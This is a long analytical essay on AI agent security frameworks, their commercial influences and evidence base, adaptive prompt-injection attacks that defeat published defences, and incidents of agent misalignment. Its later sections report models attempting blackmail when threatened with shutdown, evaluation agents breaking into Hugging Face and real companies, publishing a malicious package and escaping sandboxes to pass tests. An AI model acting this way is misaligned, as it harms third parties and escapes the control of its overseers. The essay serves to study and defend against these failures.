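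Palo Alto Networks' general advice is often better than its product claims. On misplaced trust, its guide warns that a misaligned agent may steer people into approving harmful actions, and recommends that nobody approve a high-impact action based on one agent's response alone. The product box describes filtering out manipulative instructions, such as jailbreak prompts, which would help against a fraudster's messages to the agent but would do little about a persuasive mistake the agent made by itself.

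PointGuard AI's *OWASP ASI10* has the widest gap between the problem it describes and the remedy it offers. It covers rogue agents that appear compliant while pursuing hidden objectives, and ones that game their metrics, such as an agent that deletes production backups to save money. PointGuard AI says its guardrails and kill switches "contain rogue behavior in milliseconds", but a kill switch can act that fast only after something has recognised the behaviour. The invoice agent's two payments of €9,000 would each look normal, and an agent that hides its objectives is hard to recognise. PointGuard AI gives no detection rate for such agents.

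### Bias in selection and bias in presentation

Commercial interest could distort a framework in two ways. Selection bias would keep a risk off the list because nobody sells a remedy, and presentation bias would make a listed risk look easier to solve than it is. The product pages are evidence of presentation bias, at least in how vendors use the lists. Evidence of selection bias has to come from the lists themselves.

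The older view of OWASP's directory allows a rough test of the commercial explanation, because its tags show which risks vendors and open-source developers said they could address. Of the 46 distinct tagged tools, 35 are tagged for prompt injection and only 19 for overreliance on a model's output, which OWASP later turned into the misinformation category. OWASP ranked prompt injection first and overreliance ninth, as that explanation would predict.

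A risk's OWASP rank doesn't always match the number of products that address it. Only 18 of the tools are described as addressing supply chain risks, yet OWASP moved these risks from fifth place in 2023 to third in the 2025 edition. Excessive agency, with 21 tools, also rose to third in 2026. Even where ranks and products match, the rankings could have influenced which products were built, since a company looking for something to build would sensibly start at the top of OWASP's list.

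Commercial incentives explain government guidance less well. The Five Eyes agencies have no agent security products to sell, but their guidance matches OWASP's agent list as often as Cisco's framework does. Overlap between reviewers may explain some of this. Still, the agencies departed from OWASP elsewhere, so they would probably have dropped categories they thought existed only to sell software.

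The agencies go further than the vendors in advice that leaves less to sell, such as keeping agents away from sensitive tasks. If the manufacturer followed that advice and let its clerks keep paying invoices, it would need no agent security product, so a vendor has little reason to recommend it. This looks like the strongest evidence of commercial influence on the frameworks' content, though OWASP's own principle of least agency is similar to the agencies' advice.

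Frameworks with heavy vendor involvement also include risks that no product handles well. OWASP's agent list includes misplaced human trust, and misinformation has stayed on its LLM list. Cisco published a taxonomy before it had fully mapped controls to its own objectives. A vendor can benefit from listing an unsolved risk, because a frightening list helps sell a partial remedy. But if listing unsolved risks and every omission both count as evidence for the commercial explanation, then no list could be evidence against it.

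AI laboratories have a different interest from security vendors. When an agent causes harm, the company that made the model would rather attribute the harm to the permissions the customer granted than to the model. A framework that reflected this interest would assign most controls to the deployer. Many of the agreed controls, including least privilege, logging and human approval, do fall to deployers, but there is an innocent reason for this. Only the company deploying an invoice agent, for example, can decide how much the agent may pay.

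SAFE's proposed reviews would examine models and their safeguards as well as the customer's side. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had not joined the alliance when SiliconANGLE reported on the draft, but the group was only about a week old, so their absence means little. Testing whether labs shift responsibility would require comparing how many controls lab-written frameworks and other frameworks assign to the model's developer.

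### What vendors contribute

Vendors and other companies that run many agents have information that outsiders lack. NVIDIA reports that Uber's partly open-source monitoring system covers more than 200,000 agent sessions a day and reconstructs each one from the prompt to the outcome. Akamai contributes findings from its own data on internet attacks. An academic with a laboratory agent, or a government agency relying on voluntary reports, would have trouble collecting similar data. Excluding companies with products to sell would also exclude many of the engineers who have repaired these systems.

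Sponsors can even fund evidence that doesn't serve their commercial interests. OWASP says sponsorship supports its data-gathering initiative, among other work. If sponsorship helped pay for the 2026 incident analysis, security companies helped fund the finding that practitioners had underrated misinformation, a risk that relatively few of those companies had a product for.

Anyone can comment on the SAFE draft, propose changes to the Agent Control Standard on GitHub, or contribute to OWASP, so critics have a way to object. But most of the input can still come from vendors, because objecting takes time and vendors can pay people to do it. Zenity has a director of standards, while the manufacturer's security team has an invoice agent to launch and may never read the draft.

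OWASP could make the remaining suspicion of vendor bias easier to test by publishing its practitioner votes by type of employer. If people who sell security products and people who only buy them ranked the risks similarly, selection bias would look unlikely. Publishing the rejected categories, with the reasons, would also help, because they would include any risk that commercial interest had kept off the list.

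## What evidence the frameworks rest on

A framework can be wrong even if its authors have nothing to sell. It may omit a threat, rank a small risk above a large one, or recommend a control that doesn't work. The manufacturer would have to look for threats outside the framework's list to learn whether the list was complete for its invoice agent. It would need to know how often each threat causes a loss, and how large the loss is, to rank them. It would have to attack the agent with and without a filter to learn whether the filter works. Evidence for one of these claims does little to support the others. For example, a thousand recorded prompt injections would prove that the risk is real, but not that any particular filter stops it.

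### Validation by mapping

Authors often support a claim that their framework is complete by mapping it to an established one, showing that every entry in the established framework has a counterpart in theirs. Arora and Hastings (2025), in *Securing Agentic AI Systems*, do this for MAAIS, a design with seven layers of controls, from infrastructure and data to monitoring and audit. They derived the layers from a literature review, then matched them to attacker tactics in MITRE ATLAS. For example, they matched data theft to the data and infrastructure layers. All 12 tactics in their table have at least one matching layer, which they present as validation.

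The match shows that MAAIS has a layer for each of the 12 tactics, but not that the controls in that layer would stop an attack. For example, Arora and Hastings assign reconnaissance to the monitoring layer, but a fraudster could learn a lot about the invoice agent by sending a few ordinary invoices and seeing which ones it pays, and the logs would look normal. The layers are also so broad that almost any tactic would fit one of them.

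All 12 tactics in the table also appear in ATT&CK, the older catalogue for conventional networks. The table omits two ATLAS tactics that MITRE created for AI: gaining access to a model and preparing an attack on it. The mapping therefore compares a framework for agents with the part of ATLAS that is least specific to AI.

Even a full match with ATLAS could not reveal an omission that both frameworks share, because the table would have no row for it. For example, Arora and Hastings's background section gives, as one reason why agents need better security, the case of an assistant that manages someone's finances and makes an unauthorised transaction by mistake. ATLAS covers only what adversaries do, so mapping to it can't test whether MAAIS would prevent that mistake.

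If two teams list threats independently, the overlap between their lists can be used to estimate how many threats both missed. Ecologists use the same reasoning to estimate animal populations from two surveys. Suppose one team finds 40 threats to the invoice agent and another finds 30, with 24 on both lists. The second team found 24 of the first team's 40, or 60%. If its 30 threats are also 60% of all threats, the total is 50. The teams found 46 between them, so about four remain.

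If both teams had learned from the same frameworks, they might have had 28 threats in common. The estimated total would then drop to about 43, and because the teams would have found 42 of those, their lists would look nearly complete. Many agent frameworks have common reviewers and borrowed categories, which make them look similarly complete to anyone who treats agreement as a sign of completeness.

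### The Crew Scaler study

Nguyen and colleagues, who work with an organisation called Crew Scaler, looked for omissions more directly in a March 2026 response to a NIST request for information. They used a generative AI model to propose about 1,700 threats from an 86-chapter description of how multi-agent systems work. A professional with an NVIDIA certification in agentic AI then reviewed the threats for accuracy, scope and redundancy. The team scored 16 frameworks on the 193 threats that remained, which were grouped into nine categories.

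Unlike mapping, this method can find threats that no framework lists, and the team reports five. But the model's training data probably included many of the frameworks, and a reviewer can reject an implausible threat more easily than notice a missing one. The starting material also favours NVIDIA's products. One of its ten parts is about the company's NeMo software, and one of the threats concerns Fleet Command, another NVIDIA product.

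Many of the items overlap. Several describe an attacker running up a company's computing bill, through long audio recordings, expensive planning, repeated evaluations or floods of database queries. OWASP's LLM list treats these as one risk, "Unbounded Consumption". A framework with one good general entry could score well or badly on the whole group, depending on whether the scorers required it to name each variant. The scores therefore partly reflect how finely the team divided each subject.

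The headline results are hard to reconcile. OWASP's agentic work ranked first, with 65.3% coverage, yet according to the abstract, "no reviewed framework achieves majority coverage of any single category". If OWASP covered at most half of the items in each of the nine categories, it could cover at most half of the whole list, or 96 of the 193 items. A figure of 65.3% would mean about 126.

Both statements can be true if "coverage" has two meanings. The 65.3% may be OWASP's average score as a share of the maximum on the team's three-point scale, while "majority coverage" may mean an average of at least 2, the minimum the team expected. If the scale runs from 1 to 3, OWASP's average would be 0.653 × 3 = 1.96, just short of 2. But a framework with the lowest score on every item would then still get 33.3%. Measured from the bottom of the scale, OWASP's coverage would be (1.96 − 1) ÷ 2, or 48%.

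The same correction changes the lowest result more. Non-determinism, the category for unpredictable behaviour, averaged 1.231, which is 41% of the maximum but only about 12% of the distance from the bottom of the scale to the top. Data leakage came second from last, at 1.340, although disclosure of sensitive information is second on OWASP's LLM list. This is probably because the team required each threat to differ from documented ones, which left it with unusual leakage items.

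The study gives some support to the claim that, of the 16 frameworks it compares, OWASP's agentic work covers the most of its list of threats. It doesn't show that OWASP covers two-thirds of the threats to agents, though a buyer who sees "65.3%" will probably conclude that.

### How OWASP ranks risks

OWASP's LLM list has the best-documented ranking of any major framework. Steve Wilson told ReversingLabs that the risks were purely theoretical when the project first drew up the list. Even in 2026, the project's leaders gave the vote of hundreds of practitioners three times the weight of the incident record, because they feared that one noisy year of data could override the practitioners' judgement. Invicti lists the changes in rank.

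| Risk | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt Injection | 1 | 1 |
| Sensitive Information Disclosure | 2 | 2 |
| Excessive Agency | 6 | 3 |
| Supply Chain | 3 | 4 |
| Data and Model Poisoning | 4 | 5 |
| Unbounded Consumption | 10 | 6 |
| Misinformation | 9 | 7 |
| Hidden Context Exposure (formerly System Prompt Leakage) | 7 | 8 |
| Vector and Embedding Weaknesses | 8 | 9 |
| Improper Output Handling | 5 | 10 |

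A weighted average of ranks would not produce the final order, although ReversingLabs reports that the balance between vote and incidents determined every position. Prompt injection came first in the vote but outside the top ten by incidents, so its average rank would be at least 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11 = 3.5. According to Invicti, the vote and the incident data match fully on sensitive information disclosure. If it was second on both measures, its average would be 2 and it should have come first.

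OWASP may have averaged scores instead of ranks, and a very large lead in the vote could then have kept prompt injection on top. It may also have adjusted for the "defense effect", its argument that heavy spending on defence keeps the incident count low. Invicti calls this the main reason prompt injection held its place. Checking the ranking requires the vote totals and the formula.

Excessive agency's new position is better supported, since both the vote and the incidents backed it. But the number of incidents also depends on how many agents companies run. If companies ran ten times as many agents and had three times as many incidents, excessive agency would rise on the list even though the average agent had become safer. The manufacturer would learn more from the number of incidents per agent and the typical loss.

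Larry Maccherone, founder of Lumenize, doubts that excessive agency should rank so high. He told ReversingLabs that an AI system needs enough agency to find and repair its own faults, so restricting that agency could make the system less secure. Incident records can't settle this disagreement because they don't include the failures that an agent prevented or repaired.

Less is public about how OWASP ranked its list of agent risks. The OWASP GenAI Security Project calls its guidance "data-driven", and Sotiropoulos says the project drew on incidents, exploits and expert views, then held a consultation that included Airbus, JPMorgan and the UK's financial regulator. The launch post by Sotiropoulos and colleagues does not describe any vote, weights or scoring rule. "Rogue Agents" may be tenth because the experts considered it the smallest of the ten risks, or only because one entry had to be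 last, but a security team that works down the list will reach it last in either case.

### Attacks that adapt to the defence

Claims about controls are the easiest of the three to test, because researchers can build an agent and attack it. They usually report the attack success rate, which is the share of attempts in which the agent carries out the attacker's task, and utility, which is the share of legitimate tasks it completes. Both matter, because an invoice agent that refused every payment would stop all fraudulent payments but also fail to make any legitimate ones.

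Many tests use a fixed set of attacks, often ones that predate the defence. Real attackers can adapt, and *PIPETTE* (2026) distinguishes two ways of doing so. An attacker can use knowledge of the defence to design an attack around it, or try repeatedly and revise the attack after each result. A fraudster who has read the product manual and can send invoices every day may do both.

Adaptive attacks can succeed far more often than fixed ones. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, published in January 2025 by NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), describes a test of agents running on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The test used AgentDojo, a public benchmark with simulated office, travel, messaging and banking tools. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute developed new attacks on some of the office tasks and tried them on others they had set aside. The strongest existing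 attack succeeded 11% of the time, and the strongest new one 81%. The new attacks also worked in the travel, messaging and banking environments, so an attacker may not need to know much about the target company.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences, most with originally reported attack success rates near zero. Some were designed to stop prompt injection and others to stop jailbreaks, in which users themselves try to get forbidden output from a model. The researchers, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, attacked each defence with the method they thought most likely to beat it. They used several kinds of automated search and a contest with more than 500 people. The table gives results for some of the defences against prompt injection.

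| Defence | How it works | Success of automated adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Marks trusted text, or repeats the user's request | Above 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | A separate model screens for attacks | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | A separate model screens for attacks | 71% |
| MELON | Runs the agent again with a different request and compares its actions | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

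Fixed attacks had succeeded as little as 1% of the time against the two defences in the first row, and 2% against MetaSecAlign. The screening results raise the most doubt about the frameworks' advice, because input filtering is the one control that the Five Eyes agencies, OWASP, Cisco and MCP-38 all recommend outright. Many successful injections read like routine business notes. A filter strict enough to stop them would also stop legitimate notes, such as a supplier's real notice that it has changed banks. Nasr and colleagues still consider filters useful against unsophisticated attackers.

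The attackers in these experiments had ample computing power, and in the tests of filters they could see the filter's confidence scores. A fraudster may have neither advantage, and one who emails invoices learns little more than whether the money arrives. But the human contestants also had limited feedback, and as a group they succeeded in every scenario they attempted. The automated search succeeded in 69% of a subset of scenarios. The percentages in the table come from different benchmarks, so PIGuard's 71% doesn't prove that it is the best of these defences.

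Attackers also succeed more often when they can try repeatedly. When CAISI repeated five kinds of attack 25 times each, average success rose from 57% to 80%. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025. In coding tasks, attackers succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. If the attempts were independent, the figure for a hundred would be about 99% (1 − 0.953^100), so some attacks evidently fail however often someone repeats them. Even so, a low success rate per attempt may be unacceptable for an agent that reads thousands of invoices.

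Larger tests in 2026 found no model immune to hijacking. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack 13 leading models and succeeded at least once against each. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), the paper on the same contest, adds that participants could see the agent's response before deciding whether to submit an attack for judging. Most of the models ran with extended reasoning switched off, which may have made them easier or harder to fool than in normal use.

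One success among so many attempts is a poor measure of ordinary risk, and the differences between models are more useful to a buyer. Some models resisted attacks far better than others, and the more capable models were not always more secure. Attacks that worked on the more robust models often worked on weaker ones, but the reverse was seldom true. Choosing a robust model would therefore reduce the invoice agent's risk but not remove it.

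*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an automated attacker that tried to extract secrets from a model, revising its methods over hundreds of rounds. It made more than 20,000 attacks on nine arrangements of defences. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. Only ordinary program code that checked each reply before the user saw it let nothing through, in 15,000 attacks. If those attacks were independent and future ones resemble them, the failure rate is below 0.02% with 95% confidence, by the rule of thumb of 3 ÷ the number of trials. However, a program can recognise a known secret in a reply more easily than a fraudulent bank account.

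### Defences outside the model

Because of results like these, many researchers no longer rely on the model to resist attacks. Instead, they put a conventional program between the model and its tools to allow or block each action according to rules. OWASP now gives similar advice. In its 2026 LLM list (as reported by Infosecurity Magazine), it tells developers to assume that attackers will eventually get past the model's defences, and to limit what the model can do. Wilson's own recommendations, summarised in *The hardest AI security problems* (Constantin, 2026), include read-only tools and a policy check between the model and other systems.

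CaMeL is one of the best-known designs of this kind. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) explains that it divides the work between two models. One turns the user's request into a program of steps, and the other reads untrusted documents but can't change the steps. Hidden text on an invoice could not add a payment to the program, but it could still supply a false account number for a payment already there. CaMeL therefore also tracks where each piece of data came from and restricts where it may go.

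Narisetty and colleagues collected results that developers of such systems had reported. CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and no injections of the kind it was meant to stop succeeded. Progent, which applies rules to each tool call, reduced the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0%. Most of this evidence came from tests with fixed attacks, which had also made the 12 defences in *The Attacker Moves Second* look strong.

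Narisetty and colleagues then tested Progent themselves, using a small open model. Fixed attacks succeeded 25.8% of the time without Progent and 4.2% with it. An attack they wrote specifically for Progent succeeded 2.6% of the time, less often than the fixed attacks, so an attacker free to choose would have used the fixed ones. The result shows only that one attempt at adaptation failed, and the researchers call it a single small-scale data point.

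Later results depend heavily on who writes the rules and how complete they are. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) tested CaMeL against attacks that work through the data an agent handles, and 23.1% succeeded under its normal rules. None succeeded under strict rules, which also track how untrusted data affects the program's decisions, but complete rules are much harder to write for real systems. In *Only What You've Signed up For* (2026), adaptive attackers never got past rules that people had fixed in advance, but they succeeded in about 10% of the banking scenarios when a language model selected the rules.

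Defences can also make an agent much less useful. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) reports that selected older test cases produced no successful attacks against a recent model, so they could not distinguish good defences from bad ones. On new cases, 17.5% of attacks succeeded without a defence, 7.5% with a filter called PromptArmor and 2.5% with CaMeL. But the agent completed 90% of its tasks with PromptArmor and only 27.5% with CaMeL. All these percentages are multiples of 2.5, which suggests that there were 40 cases. If so, CaMeL stopped two more attacks than PromptArmor but completed 25 fewer tasks.

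*INFUSE* (2026) reports even less favourable results. It tested Progent and a simplified version of CaMeL and found no clear reduction in attacks. Progent also cut utility by 64–75% on three of the four models with utility measurements. The researchers had adapted both defences for agents that use a command line, and they caution that the results may not apply to other versions. Even so, the results show that a company can't assume a published design will work as well after its own engineers have adapted it.

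Fixed rules suit the invoice agent because its job is narrow. A rule that it may pay only accounts a clerk has confirmed is easy to write and hard to bypass with hidden text. A general office assistant would need rules for thousands of situations, and a gap in any of them could let an attack through.

Most of these experiments concern prompt injection, and they leave several popular controls untested. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) sets out a broader comparison that includes human approval and judges each family of defences by the agent's actual effects under the same attacker. Logging and separate agent identities would need other tests because they are mainly meant to help people detect and trace incidents.

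ReversingLabs reports that OWASP's leaders believe the 2026 incident data finally gives them evidence for advising companies to contain a fooled model. The data can show that fooled models cause harm, but to show that containment reduces the harm, OWASP would have to compare companies that practise it with companies that don't.

### Whether compliance reduces breaches

Some comparisons of this kind exist in conventional security. Insurers and brokers are well placed to make them because they know which controls customers reported and which customers later made claims. In *Using data to prioritize cybersecurity investments* (2023), the broker Marsh McLennan compared security questionnaires with later incidents. Organisations that automatically applied secure settings to their systems were about a sixth as likely to have an incident as those that didn't. Multi-factor authentication, which requires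 a second proof of identity at login, had a much smaller effect, and only when organisations used it everywhere it mattered. Here too, expert opinion disagreed with the record, since insurers had traditionally given multi-factor authentication more weight than secure settings.

The UK government reports that organisations with the controls from Cyber Essentials, its certificate in basic security, make 92% fewer insurance claims. The controls probably account for some of the difference, but organisations that adopt them may also train their staff better and replace old equipment sooner. Such comparisons can also make good controls look useless or even harmful, because the companies that attackers target most have the strongest reason to buy protection.

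A company's reason for adopting a control may also affect how much the control helps. Juhee Kwon and Eric Johnson studied American healthcare organisations in *Proactive Versus Reactive Security Investments in the Healthcare Sector* (2014). Those that invested in security before a breach had fewer failures later, but the benefit was smaller when outside pressure had prompted the investment. If the same holds for agents, a company that adopts a framework to satisfy a customer's questionnaire may gain less than one that adopts it to solve a problem.

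No comparable study of AI agent frameworks appears to exist. Vendor surveys count the companies that had incidents but don't show which controls would have prevented them. An insurer could start such a study by asking customers which framework they follow, how many agents they run and what those agents may do without approval, then comparing the answers with claims. Collecting enough claims to analyse may take years, and the agents will have changed by then.

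In *Unfalsifiability of security claims* (2016), Microsoft researcher Cormac Herley identified a deeper difficulty. A successful attack proves that a system is insecure, but no observation proves that a system is secure, since an attack may not have happened yet. Nobody can therefore refute the claim that a control is necessary for security. If a company does without the control and suffers no breach, the control's advocates can reply that the company has been lucky. By contrast, one successful attack refutes the claim that a control is sufficient.

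Herley concluded that security advice tends to accumulate. A new attack, real or imagined, is a reason to add a control, but no evidence can show that an existing control is unnecessary. A top-ten list is less prone to this, because a new entry has to replace an old one. Even so, OWASP kept all ten of its LLM categories in 2026.

Framework authors can make their claims testable by writing about losses instead of security in general. The claim "Agents need a payment cap to be secure" is impossible to refute, but an insurer could check whether companies with a payment cap lose less to fraudulent invoices than similar companies without one.

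### Guidance before trials

A reasonable defense of the frameworks is that guidance can't wait for trials, because companies are deploying agents now. An agency that waited for several years of claims data would leave them to guess. Some controls also need very little evidence to justify them. An agent with no access to the company's bank account can't pay a fraudster from it, and removing access the agent never uses has almost no downside.

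The reply is less convincing for controls that are expensive or may backfire. A filter costs money and blocks some legitimate invoices. Shen and colleagues warn that frequent approval requests can train a clerk to click "yes". Useful tests also don't always take years. Narisetty and colleagues ran theirs on a single graphics processor, and CAISI's staff took only several days to improve and extend AgentDojo.

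Publishers could issue guidance immediately and state the evidence for each control beside it. ATLAS already rates attacks in a similar way, distinguishing those that are feasible from those seen in real use. For controls, a framework might note that adaptive attackers have beaten most input filters in published tests, that fixed rules on tool use have held up in a few small tests, and that logging has no comparable test. With a limited budget, the manufacturer could then confirm its suppliers' bank accounts and enforce its payment cap before paying for a filter.

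## Agents that cause harm without an attacker

Checking suppliers' bank accounts and capping each payment at €10,000 would not have stopped the manufacturer's agent from splitting the €18,000 invoice. The account was correct, and nobody had tampered with anything.

### Three questions that define a misaligned agent

*Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) defines misalignment as a model having goals that deviate from what its developers or deployers intended, and treats mistakes separately. This definition excludes an agent whose payment tool sends every transfer twice because of a programming error, which would count if misalignment meant any unintended action without an attacker. A company can't look up its agent's goals, but it can examine what the agent did and what information it had, and ask three questions.

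1. Did anyone instruct the harm? If hidden text on an invoice told the agent to pay a fraudster, an attacker hijacked it. If a dishonest clerk gave the order through the normal interface, the clerk misused it.
2. Did the agent have permission? An agent that can delete supplier records, but never needs to, is over-permissioned. Being able to do something is also different from being authorised to do it.
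3. Did the agent have evidence that the action was unwanted? If it had none, a bug, an honest mistake or a missing instruction is the likelier explanation. If it had evidence and went ahead anyway, without anyone instructing the harm, it was misaligned.

An agent can be both over-permissioned and misaligned, because "over-permissioned" describes how the company set it up and "misaligned" describes what it did. The definition doesn't require malice. Pistillo and colleagues point out that US government definitions of insider risk already cover harm done "wittingly or unwittingly".

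For the split payment, the third question is the difficult one. If the agent's instructions said that a clerk must approve any invoice above €10,000, it had clear evidence. If the cap was only in the payment tool's code, the agent might have seen one payment fail and tried a smaller amount, as a person does at a cash machine.

### The blackmail experiment of 2025

In June 2025 Anthropic published *Agentic Misalignment*, an experiment on 16 models from several developers. Each model worked as an email agent at a fictional company. In the best-known scenario, the model read that an executive was about to shut it down and was having an affair. Nobody had told the models to blackmail him, but Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash tried to in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%.

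A common objection is that the scenario was contrived. The researchers had put the threat and the means of blackmail in the same inbox and left few other ways out, so a model might reasonably have treated the emails as a story to complete. Anthropic acknowledged this and said it knew of no such case in real use. But Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail far more often in runs where it wrote that the situation was real (55.1%) than in runs where it wrote that it was being tested (6.5%), which counts against the objection.

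These models are now old, and the rates describe one carefully built scenario. Pistillo and colleagues also caution that misbehaviour in adversarial tests does not mean a model will behave that way once deployed. The incidents of 2026 are better evidence on this point because, although they also began in tests, they harmed real companies.

### The Hugging Face breach

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, disclosed a break-in. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes a log of more than 17,000 attacker events. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models were responsible.

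OpenAI had been running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a known software vulnerability into a working attack. The company had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber work to measure what the models could do. The agents were supposed to have no internet access and could fetch software packages only through an internal service called Artifactory.

Many of the tasks were probably impossible. According to OpenAI's technical report, 198 of the 898 have never been solved by any model. Agents stuck on such tasks looked for other ways to pass. They exploited a previously unknown flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet, found login credentials that Hugging Face users had accidentally published, and uploaded a dataset that made Hugging Face's servers reveal confidential files. Between 11 and 13 July they ran their own code on 41 production workers and downloaded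 four private code repositories.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives the most detailed account of the agents' reasoning. METR, which evaluates AI models, sent two staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research to OpenAI for six days. They examined about 1,300 transcripts, including the reasoning the models write before they act. METR took no payment, though OpenAI gave it free use of a model for the analysis and could remove confidential details from the report.

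METR found that the instructions allowed the agents to exploit only one specified vulnerability, and that the agents understood this. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another admitted that the attack was outside the intended scope, but reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." The peers were other agents, which had found a way to exchange messages. Roughly 700 of them joined the attack.

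A few agents did hold back. One refused to take part, and another vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access to data because it considered this social engineering. METR found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none of them alerted one.

These findings contradict some of the early reporting. Fortune (2026) wrote in July that the AI didn't know it was hacking, but many of the agents recognised that they had no authority to be in Hugging Face's systems. Fortune also quoted a Hugging Face employee who said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". That may well be right, since the agents were trying to pass a test, not to damage Hugging Face.

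METR and OpenAI disagree somewhat about the agents' motive. OpenAI concluded that the agents were looking for solutions to copy. METR thinks they mainly wanted to learn how the test's scoring program worked. The agents had already worked out how to calculate the correct answers, but believed that the scoring program would read their transcripts and reject any answer obtained by cheating. As METR understands it, OpenAI ran no such check, so the agents could have submitted the answers and passed without attacking anyone.

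The evidence on motive is fairly weak. METR had GPT-5.6 Sol, which had itself taken part in the attack, sort 100 of the agents by motive, and did not have time to check the labels closely.

OpenAI's report attributes the behaviour to a rare combination of impossible tasks, models trained to persist, and messages between agents. It also found that training had rewarded similar behaviour. One agent, asked to recreate a software library, broke into the place where the original was stored and copied it, and the training process counted this as a success. Agents tried to probe the surrounding systems more often as training went on.

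OpenAI's security staff had also missed warnings. A monitoring tool flagged the test on 27 June, and the staff on call advised against stopping it because they saw no need. On 5 July OpenAI discovered that someone had gained administrator access to Artifactory. It made repairs and resumed the cyber tests two days later.

No human told the agents to attack, they had no permission to do so, and they had plenty of evidence that the attack was unwanted. Agents did receive requests from other agents and may have taken them for instructions, but only 25 of the 100 agents in METR's sample gave an assignment or division of labour as a reason for joining.

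### The four incidents at Anthropic

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, describes three cases in which the company's models broke into real organisations. In September, Anthropic added a fourth case and published a much longer assessment.

All four happened during capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a fictional company's machine and retrieve a secret. The instructions stated that the model had no internet access, but it did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the exercises. The instructions also didn't specify which systems were off limits.

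- Claude Opus 4.7 failed to find the secret on its assigned target, then found a real company with almost the same name. In four separate runs it attacked that company. In the worst of them, it downloaded user data and deleted an account.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, the public site from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen outside systems installed it. One belonged to a security company and leaked its credentials, which the model used to enter that company's database.
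- An unreleased research model lost contact with its target when the machine shut down on schedule. It decided that the internet it could reach was a replica, broke into neighbouring systems, and stopped after recognising a real company's name.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable. It tried to abandon the exercise, but the command for doing so didn't work. It tried seven more times during the run, and also broke into an outside system and read one person's private information.

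In July, Anthropic judged the first three incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The models had been told they were offline, so they had some reason to think everything they found was part of the exercise. By September, Anthropic had revised this judgment, saying it had relied too heavily on what the models wrote about their own beliefs and that their behaviour showed biased reasoning and recklessness.

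The main change was a set of experiments. Anthropic's researchers cut off the transcript of an incident just before an important action, changed the evidence the model saw, and reran the model from there many times. If a false belief had caused the action, correcting the belief should have prevented it.

Correcting Mythos 5's belief that the target was simulated mostly did not stop it. Adding signs of a real network just before it committed to publishing the package raised the share of runs in which it wrote that the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead about as often as before. Only an explicit statement that the server was on the public internet stopped it from using that route, and even then it looked for a simulated alternative in 22% of runs.

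Separate copies of Mythos 5, shown the system outputs one at a time without the rest of the transcript, classified 79% of them as coming from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly stated that conclusion in its written reasoning for about 1%. The model could therefore recognise the evidence, but not during the task.

Opus 4.7 gave a different result. It had already written that the company was real, so a record proving that the business had existed for years made no difference. The model acted against the target in 69% of runs, but this fell to 23% when a notice on the company's system said that access was not permitted, and in nearly all of those runs it only read data. A note from the operator prohibiting access stopped these actions altogether. The main failure here was that the model assumed it was authorised and almost never checked.

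The experiments also cast doubt on the most reassuring part of the July report, Anthropic's observation that its most recent model, the research model, stopped on its own after identifying the target as real. When the researchers replayed that moment, the model stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of runs. It stopped far more readily earlier in the task. If its instructions allowed it to give up an impossible task without penalty, it always did so within four turns of losing its target.

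Anthropic found no sign that the models pursued goals beyond the exercise or tried to hide what they had done. Using tools that read a model's internal activity, it found hints that Mythos 5 had unspoken doubts about the simulation, but it considers those results weak. Anthropic has agreed to give METR access to its staff and the transcripts for an independent investigation.

### How newer models behave

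For the same assessment, Anthropic built simulated versions of the incidents and ran its newer models through them. One scenario was an exercise that a model could solve only by going outside its stated limits. Another was ordinary software and data work that a model could not finish without probing or breaking out of its sandbox. The third was a simplified copy of the Hugging Face attack.

| Model | Severely harmful act in the exercise | Tried to leave its sandbox | Attacked simulated Hugging Face |
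|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% | 0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% | 0% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% | 0% |

Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did much better than Mythos 5, but in the first scenario they did somewhat worse than the older Opus models. The sandbox results matter more to most companies because they come from everyday technical work rather than hacking exercises.

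An exception to the zeros in the last column is a version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had deliberately trained to exploit flaws in its training tasks. This version attacked the simulated Hugging Face in 38% of runs, which fits OpenAI's finding that its own training had rewarded cheating.

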